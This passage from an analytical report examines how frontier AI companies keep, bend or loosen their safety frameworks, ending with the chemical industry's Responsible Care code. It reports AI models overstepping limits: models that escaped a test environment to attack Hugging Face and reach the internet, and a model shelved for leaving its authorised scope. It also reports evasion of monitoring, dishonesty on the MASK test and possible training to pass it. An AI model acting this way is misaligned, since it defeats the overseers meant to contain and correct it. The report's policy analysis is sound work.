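xAI is the clearest case. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report on testing and risks that developers usually publish with a new model (also called a model card). At Seoul the company had promised to be open about its risk assessments, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

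Signalling doesn't explain well why xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. A system card costs little compared with training a model, and journalists notice when one is missing, so a company that cared mainly about appearances should have published one unless the results were awkward. Grok 4's cyber results exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI may have preferred silence to explaining that.

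xAI's next framework, in August 2025, contained an unusually definite limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a bigger danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. xAI may have trained it to be more honest or trained it to pass the test, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

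Other leading companies have had less blatant lapses. Nolan notes that Google and OpenAI both released models before publishing the system cards for them. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model.

In its framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's article, that the earlier model's evaluations still applied. When asked again, Google said it had run additional tests that confirmed the model was safe to launch. So Google may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

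OpenAI's dispute of the same month was over the meaning of a sentence. The company had rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do so, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

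OpenAI's interpretation may have been honest, but a company that writes a rule, interprets it and measures whether it applies has a lot of room to reach a convenient answer. The case is also some evidence against the view that companies always pick the easiest interpretation. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it applied the rating as a precaution and activated the safeguards it thought the rating required.

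### A broader study of voluntary promises

The most systematic study of compliance covers an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. They cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

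The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average there was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes add up to 17%.)

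The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with a mean of 74% against 41% for the rest. The same companies have the most complete frameworks. Eight of the ten Western framework publishers signed the White House commitments, which allows a direct comparison with SaferAI's scores for the strength of their frameworks:

| Company | Evidence of keeping White House commitments | Strength of framework |
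|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two orders are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean they were identical). If frameworks were empty gestures, there would be no particular reason to expect companies with stronger ones to have a better record on other promises. However, publishing a lot raises both scores, and so would having a large policy staff. A zero in the White House study means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may already have been doing much of what they promised.

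### When a framework seems to bind

Several decisions companies made in 2025 and 2026 look like responses to their frameworks' requirements, but a law or an incident might have led to each of them anyway.

| Decision | What the framework asked for | Legal pressure | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Safeguards at the weapons threshold | No binding duty yet | None |
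| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology, July 2025 | Safeguards before release | EU duties two weeks away, fines a year away | None |
| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards during development and before release | California and EU rules in force | Hugging Face attack in July |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Less clear | California and EU rules in force | Hugging Face attack in July |

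The best evidence that companies act on their frameworks comes from 2025. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but could no longer rule this out, so it applied tighter security and filters aimed at weapons questions. OpenAI took the same precautionary approach to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. No court or regulator could have punished either company for deciding otherwise.

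But Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, later said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Even so, caution placed a moderate burden on the companies in both cases, since they added safeguards and released the models anyway.

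The more demanding promise, to halt development at the Critical level, was tested with OpenAI's Astra model. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra "as required by" its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but paused only the internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. This was not a full halt, though OpenAI had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. The promise also lapses once the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a short pause can satisfy it.

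After confirming the rating, OpenAI also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools. It warned that the safeguards could affect ordinary users too, by mistaking legitimate work for misuse and slowing, pausing or stopping it, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it could have chosen precautions that were less disruptive.

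The framework probably determined the form of this response, including the rating and the safeguards attached to it, but the July attack and the prospect of fines were also reasons for caution.

The Hugging Face attack raises doubts about whether OpenAI applied the Critical threshold consistently. Two of its models, one released and one not, had escaped a closed test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, several safety advocates thought this met the definition of Critical, which would have required a halt in July. OpenAI did not answer a question from Nolan's magazine about the rating. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading favoured Critical, but he noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and that the ones used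 in the attack may not have been severe enough. When OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model, it implied that the July models had not met the threshold.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most expensive case and the one least connected to a threshold. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI shelved the model because it did not stay reliably within its authorised scope. That is a problem of behaviour, whereas the ratings in OpenAI's framework measure ability. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It also says its stricter requirements, including stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, came after the July attack, so the attack looks like the main reason OpenAI held the model back.

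OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement. It was the company's first public release with a High rating for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card and credits the company for admitting the High rating rather than dodging it. According to the card, the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was better at evading some forms of monitoring. The delay may have kept a worse model off the market, but its replacement was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

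### Do frameworks hold off regulation?

Some critics think the frameworks' most important audience is lawmakers. Yew and Judge compare the industry's safety practices to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a wild one. They argue that companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to show when a model is dangerous, but too new for lawmakers to write into binding rules. Both claims lead to more research, often industry-funded, while the voluntary promises stay in place. Yew and Judge cite Dario Amodei's 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, which called the "nascency" of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023.

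Yew and Judge argue that a useful safety practice can also help a company avoid oversight, and that policymakers should assess it on both counts. They don't claim that the evaluations are useless or that companies are necessarily insincere.

The two industry claims are compatible, though, because a test can be good enough to justify caution and still be a poor basis for a law that will last ten years. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites on this, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. OpenAI's trouble measuring how long a model can work independently suggests that the science is immature, and it also shows how useful that immaturity can be in a dispute.

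The other reply is that if companies meant their frameworks to prevent regulation, the frameworks failed. California and the EU brought frameworks into law within two years of the first one, and Anthropic endorsed the Californian law. Critics can fairly answer that this law is mild. Johnston described SB 53 as asking a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Gallagher adds that Anthropic's compliance document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

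The critics are probably right that the frameworks influenced what kind of law passed. Testing the stronger claim, that the frameworks held off tougher rules, would require knowing what legislators would have done without them. SB 1047 was vetoed after heavy lobbying, and the companies that fought it might well have won without any framework to cite.

### Which promises do companies keep?

Companies have been most consistent in keeping their commitment to add safeguards before release. Safeguards cost money and irritate customers, but the company can still sell the product. Leading developers also usually publish their test results, though sometimes late. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps its promise to test again after a big improvement, as the Deep Think case showed. xAI kept its fixed limit on dishonesty for a week before making an exception.

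OpenAI's partial pause on Astra is the clearest public example of a company acting on a promise to halt. There is hardly any evidence on outside audits, because few companies promised them and the embedded evaluators of 2026 have only just started work.

Cost alone doesn't explain this pattern, since xAI neglected a cheap report while OpenAI accepted an expensive delay. Who decides whether the promise applies seems to matter at least as much. In nearly every case, the company itself had to conclude that its model had reached a threshold before the promise applied. Outsiders therefore see how companies respond to the dangers they acknowledge, but a company with a good record could still have crossed thresholds it never declared.

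## Why did several companies loosen their frameworks in similar ways?

Competition explains most of the loosening. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each gave themselves more room to respond to less careful rivals, and xAI made several firm promises optional. Anthropic had also learned from two years of running its policy that some of its promises were badly designed. There is less evidence that the companies copied each other's looser wording.

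### The revisions

The table lists the main changes to the published texts, including some that made them stricter.

| Date | Company | What changed | Did the company explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2 | Could lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones | Yes, in the clause |
| February 2025 | Meta, first text | Critical threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Not a revision |
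| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Could lower its safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones; dropped persuasion; added areas for research | Yes, with a change log |
| August 2025 | xAI | Replaced "would" with "may"; dropped the draft's cyber thresholds; added a limit on dishonesty | No clear reason for the looser parts |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Could weigh its risk against competitors'; made thresholds vaguer; added manipulation | No clear reason for the looser parts |
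| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Dropped its promise to pause alone; added regular risk reports | Yes, at length |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Replaced six-monthly retesting with retesting after material changes; added two risks | Yes, with a change log |
| April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | Extended the critical threshold beyond models that "uniquely enable" a scenario | In general terms |

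*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares earlier and later versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, which both companies rewrote while SaferAI was scoring them. SaferAI found that xAI committed in its February 2025 draft to letting outside red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) test its safeguards. In August the company wrote only that it "may also provide" such teams with unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify".

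xAI's changes did not all go one way. Gallagher describes the February draft as largely placeholders, so some of what xAI removed may never have been settled policy, and the August text contained the 50% limit on lying that the company made an exception to a week later.

Google DeepMind made the same move from "will" to "may". In version 2.0 it said it would update its safety cases through further testing and revised threat models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In version 3.0 it said it "may" update them if monitoring after release makes this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI acknowledges that a company can simplify its public text while keeping or even improving its internal practice. Without a stated reason, outsiders can't tell whether this has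 happened.

OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part in its work, and moved nuclear weapons to its list of research areas because nobody can study them fully without classified information. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes split safety and security experts, and noted that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

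### Exceptions for less careful rivals

A competitor-relative clause lets a company weaken its safeguards, or count a risk as smaller, because of what rivals have released. The idea is as old as the frameworks. In its 2023 proposal, METR warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones hurried ahead. It suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if it thought the risk from others was unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

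Anthropic's first policy had a narrower version, for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor was heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, the policy's second version lowered this bar. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own, though it would also press the US government to act.

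OpenAI's clause of April 2025 has the most conditions. It works like this:

1. Another developer builds or releases a system that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical threshold, without comparable safeguards.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It lowers them, says so publicly, keeps them more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

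OpenAI also takes rivals into account less conspicuously. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". That passage doesn't include the conditions about public notice and staying ahead of the rival, so a rival's release could affect an ordinary decision without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

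Meta's 2025 test applies earlier, when the company decides whether a model is dangerous at all. If attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, Meta's model doesn't "uniquely enable" the attack, so it doesn't reach the critical threshold. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with those that are "widely available". Neither company has to announce an exception, because under its own rules these cases aren't exceptions.

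Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives Anthropic's clause some credit for being open about how the company would react to others, but calls it a relaxation of commitments because it does nothing to reduce the danger from a careless rival.

### A case with three companies

Suppose companies A, B and C each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and 100 people a year try to get this help. All the numbers are invented. Attackers know which model has the weakest safeguards and all use that one. A and B have clauses like OpenAI's.

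| Step | Attempts A blocks | Attempts B blocks | Attempts C blocks | People who get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B release their models | 95% | 90% | No model yet | 10 |
| C releases a model with weak safeguards | 95% | 90% | 60% | 40 |
| A lowers its safeguards | 65% | 90% | 60% | 40 |
| B lowers its safeguards | 65% | 65% | 60% | 40 |
| C improves its safeguards | 65% | 65% | 95% | 35 |

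Neither A nor B makes things worse at the moment it loosens its safeguards, because the attackers are already using C's model and both companies stay more protective than C, as the clause requires. But when C improves its safeguards, the attackers move to A and B, and 35 people get help. If A and B had kept their safeguards, the number would have fallen back to 10. OpenAI's clause doesn't mention restoring safeguards once a rival catches up. One could argue that the exception lapses at that point, but by then customers would be used to the looser rules.

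The case also shows why companies want such clauses. As long as C is careless, A's strict safeguards annoy legitimate users and stop few attackers. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

If attackers try all three models, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, about 49 out of 100 get help when the companies block 95%, 90% and 60% of attempts. If A drops to 65%, that rises to 65 people, and if B then does the same, it rises to 75. A couldn't honestly claim that its own step made no meaningful difference, so OpenAI's clause would forbid it. The protection the clause offers therefore depends on the company's own forecast of how attackers will behave.

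Clauses without a floor are riskier. If A only had to show that it added little to the existing danger, it might drop to 55%, just below C. C could then compare itself with A and drop to 50%, and so on. SaferAI warns that one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the others in this way.

So far this is a worry about what the clauses permit. No company seems to have announced that it was using one.

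### Anthropic's third version

In version 3.0 of its framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed its default level of protection. Under the old policy, it started from strong protections and could lower them if rivals didn't have them. Williams and Freund explain that it now starts from weaker protections and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

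If all three companies in the example had this rule, each might wait at 65% for another to move, even if all of them would be content at 95%. But Anthropic added a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they are more effective than its own, provided the cost is comparable. This could break the deadlock, because one company that moved first could lead Anthropic to follow.

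Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The losses are mostly promises about future models:

- It no longer says it will pause if it can't keep the risk acceptable.
- Security strong enough to stop governments stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the whole industry.
- It merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one, at the higher level. At the lower one it had promised an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk.
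- References to nuclear and radiological weapons and to cyberattack are gone, and the policy doesn't explain why.

In return, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers any internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals as well. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on a comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

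Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and stronger models had arrived by the time it finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the hardest requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

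Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it for about a year and described it mainly as learning from design flaws. In his view, the old policy worked well when the goal was ambitious but achievable, as with Anthropic's filters against weapons questions, which needed many teams to cooperate. It worked badly for the higher levels. The company's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, potentially of years, or something with much the same effect. Staff could either try long shots or hope that the models would reach the threshold late. He also thought a company that stopped alone would seem to be raising a false alarm, because it couldn't yet prove the danger to anyone else.

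### Copying, competition and learning

The dates are compatible with copying. Anthropic broadened its clause first, Meta's relative test followed about four months later, and OpenAI's clause came two months after that. OpenAI had certainly read both texts. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it acknowledges that its new internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing risks. The phrase "net new", which OpenAI and Meta both use, therefore probably came from Meta. Microsoft gave "emerging industry standards" as its reason for retesting less often.

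But OpenAI's conditions about public notice and staying ahead of the rival are its own, while Anthropic's clause included a promise to lobby the government. Both companies could have developed METR's 2023 suggestion separately. Karnofsky was also pressing for changes at Anthropic from about the time Meta published, before OpenAI did. And if companies simply followed the leader, some should have dropped their own halting conditions after Anthropic's decision in February 2026. Williams and Freund feared that others would use that decision as an excuse. No company has clearly done so yet, and Meta widened its critical threshold two months later.

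Competitive pressure fits the evidence better. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". She also quotes a prediction that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made in July 2024, before any of these revisions, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The timing supports their prediction. Companies were competing just as hard in 2023, but their models were far from the thresholds, so the promises did not yet constrain them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it was "on the cusp" of models that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and in May Anthropic had to activate its stronger protections for the first time. Anthropic then gave up the most demanding promises and kept those it was already meeting.

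But competition doesn't explain every change. Google DeepMind gains no competitive advantage by leaving the names of three councils out of a document. Lawyers may be responsible for vaguer wording of that sort, since they would want fewer specific promises on paper as the EU's rules took effect and California's approached. xAI's case is closer to avoidance, because the company removed the cyber thresholds after releasing a model that had exceeded them.

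If companies were mainly learning, one would expect them to give reasons for their changes and to tighten some rules while loosening others. Anthropic did both. For example, it added a category for the risk that a model might sabotage the training of its successors, and its risk reports go further than its earlier publications. OpenAI did both to a lesser degree. xAI and Google DeepMind made additions but didn't explain what they removed.

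Anthropic's explanation is weakened by the fact that a company has every reason to call a promise mistaken once it becomes a burden. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning earlier commitments, and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made them. Karnofsky answers that he always saw the first policy as a draft and never counted on a company pausing alone. That may well have been his view, but Anthropic had called its policy a public commitment, and many people believed it.

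Williams and Freund reacted badly to the new version of Anthropic's framework at first, but came to think it better than the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the promise's exception, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

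Learning and competition are difficult to separate here because part of what Anthropic learned was how much it would lose by acting alone. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation that help explain the connection. Players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster, and when they don't know where the danger point is, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. The unclear results of Anthropic's biology tests put AI companies in a similar position, since a company that can't show where the danger starts can't easily persuade its rivals to stop there.

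### After the incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to plan a stricter framework. The company first promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August it announced that it would change the framework to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models could do.

Some stricter rules took effect immediately. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, and Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 involved in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they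 can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

These rules soon faced a test on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a faulty network setting and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research team to write its own shutdown procedure.

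By 18 November OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It trains its frontier models without live access to the internet. These requirements are stricter than those in the 2025 framework, which mostly took effect at release unless a model was Critical. But OpenAI keeps some discretion here too, since it writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

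In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level on 1 September 2026 under the old text, and no new version seems to have appeared by 18 November. The latest known frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI also predate the attack. So the tightening has happened in companies' practices and announcements, which they can reverse more easily than a published policy. There is also a dispute about who would apply the rules at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

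The pauses are only weak evidence against Karnofsky's view that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's stoppages lasted days or weeks and followed incidents more than thresholds. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said its decision was unrelated to any security incident.

Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. Society could raise the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI argues that common standards would prevent careful companies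 from being at a competitive disadvantage, and complains that it had paused at its own expense without knowing whether other laboratories were meeting comparable standards.

OpenAI used the same reasoning in its April 2025 clause, but there it treated a rival's carelessness as a reason to lower its own safeguards rather than to raise everyone's, as it does now. In the three-company example, a common rule would hold C at 90% or more, and A and B would have no reason to move.

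The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and its suggested measure is weak. OpenAI wants to start from perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and combine it with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

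## Is it good for safety that the frameworks are alike?

Ten frameworks with the same headings could make the industry safer or only make it look safer. A common form helps outsiders compare companies, but if every company also works from the same short list of dangers, they may all miss the same danger. The chemical and nuclear power industries adopted common codes after disasters, and their records suggest that a code matters less than having someone who checks compliance and can act on what they find.

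### What a common form makes possible

The most obvious benefit of similar frameworks is that they are easier to compare. SaferAI could score twelve companies on the same 65 criteria because the companies had written the same kind of document. SaferAI's researchers argue in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when one company makes a specific promise, such as hiring outside auditors, its rivals can't easily call that promise impractical and have an example to borrow from. Investors and business customers can also use the scores to judge what risks they are taking on.

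A shared vocabulary, which the frameworks don't have yet, would also help, because auditors and regulators could apply what they learned at one company to the next. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which any organisation can use, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices.

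Even basic words differ between the standards and the frameworks. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, while most frameworks leave the word undefined. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing a level of risk with what the organisation has decided it can accept, whereas an evaluation in the frameworks is a test of what a model can do. An auditor from the medical device industry who asked an AI company for its risk evaluation might receive test scores that don't show how likely or severe the resulting harm would be.

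Ziosi and colleagues think the frameworks and general risk-management standards can learn from each other. Aviation accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The frameworks mostly describe scenarios instead of giving numbers, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity is as dangerous as its "High" level in biology. The standards also require enough staff and money for managing risk, which most frameworks don't mention. The frameworks have practices that general standards lack or rarely include, such as a quick first test that triggers a fuller one, channels for reporting serious incidents, and testing by outsiders.

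Several of the memo's authors work for SaferAI or for standards organisations, so they would be expected to see value in standards. Keeping a standard current would also be difficult. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. At that pace, a standard for vocabulary could probably last, but one that set particular tests or thresholds would be out of date long before its first review.

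Companies should also find it easier to copy good practices from one another when their frameworks follow the same plan. They have copied little so far, since a company that combined its peers' best practices would score three times as high as the typical one. SaferAI concludes that the frameworks currently do more to help companies improve their own risk management than to help outsiders hold them to account, because so much of the wording leaves the decision to the company.

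### What no company promises to look for

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that aren't already on their lists. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes how it would search for them. No company scored above 10% for using unexpected red-teaming results to update its account of how harm could happen. By contrast, according to Ziosi and colleagues, general risk standards give organisations a procedure for finding risks and let them draw up their own lists.

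These scores probably overstate the problem. Ziosi and colleagues give Meta some credit for its threat modelling and its workshops with outside experts, which could reveal new dangers. SaferAI gave Meta 10% or less because it wanted an explicit plan to discover unidentified categories of risk. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but SaferAI graded only the frameworks, so it couldn't tell whether the company still did it. The scores therefore show that no company has promised to search for unidentified risks, though some may be doing so.

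Copying makes a gap like this more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three companies has a 20% chance of leaving the most important danger off its list. The chance that all three leave it out is 0.8% if they work independently and 20% if two of them copy the first. Real companies rely on much the same science, so they would miss some of the same things even without copying. Listing a danger in one company's framework protects other companies' users only if those companies read the list and act on it, which is easier when the documents have a common form.

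Mengesha identifies another gap that the frameworks share. They concentrate on tests, limits on use and conditions for release, and contain little about how companies, governments and the operators of critical infrastructure would respond together to a serious incident if prevention failed. One of the paper's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that ends up compromising safety procedures in biology laboratories. Frameworks treat cyberattack and biology as separate subjects, so they could fail to cover the second case.

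Mengesha thinks companies neglect this work because preparation benefits everyone, while the company that pays for it bears the whole cost. The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work roughly as follows:

1. An independent panel writes a library of possible emergencies, and a public authority maintains it.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
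3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
4. Organisations with good plans get advantages such as easier access to government contracts, and those that post a bond lose it if they fail to act as promised.

Other fields already coordinate in similar ways. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents.

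Nobody has tried the registry, and AI incidents may be harder to categorize than outbreaks or reactor faults. The response gap is also narrower than the paper implies, since some frameworks cover incident reporting, California requires it, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about threats. These arrangements let others know about an incident, but they don't settle who will do what about it. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident involved two companies from the start.

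Mengesha's solution would make companies more alike by having them file their plans in a standard form. Charley Johnson, in *The Responsible AI Cage*, is more suspicious of similarity itself. He applies DiMaggio and Powell's theory to "responsible AI", the field of ethics principles, advisory boards and advice on adopting AI. When every organisation in a field takes the same approach, he argues, the field has nothing to compare it with and may not notice when it stops working. People who ask whether to adopt AI at all also begin to look naive, because everyone else is discussing how to adopt it.

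Johnson's essay is an argument, and its evidence that principles seldom change decisions is anecdotal. It doesn't discuss frontier safety frameworks, so applying it to them is an analogy. The analogy fits in that the frameworks assume a company will keep building more capable models unless a test gives it a reason to stop, which leaves little room for the question of whether to build them. It fits less well because companies still differ widely in their thresholds and in how much they promise.

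The study of American hospitals is better evidence that variety is useful, because the efficiency gains came at the hospitals that tailored quality management to their own needs. Variety also helps researchers, who can't tell whether a common code works unless some companies haven't adopted it. In the chemical industry, most companies hadn't.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade group, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter on trade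 associations' environmental codes that such codes have appeared only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe. Frontier AI companies are now in much the same position.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the codes specified what companies should do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel members that persistently broke the rules, but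 it had never done so.

The frameworks have a similar design, since each company writes its own thresholds and usually judges whether a model has reached them.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the American government's register of toxic emissions, which gave them data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. The analysis had three main steps:

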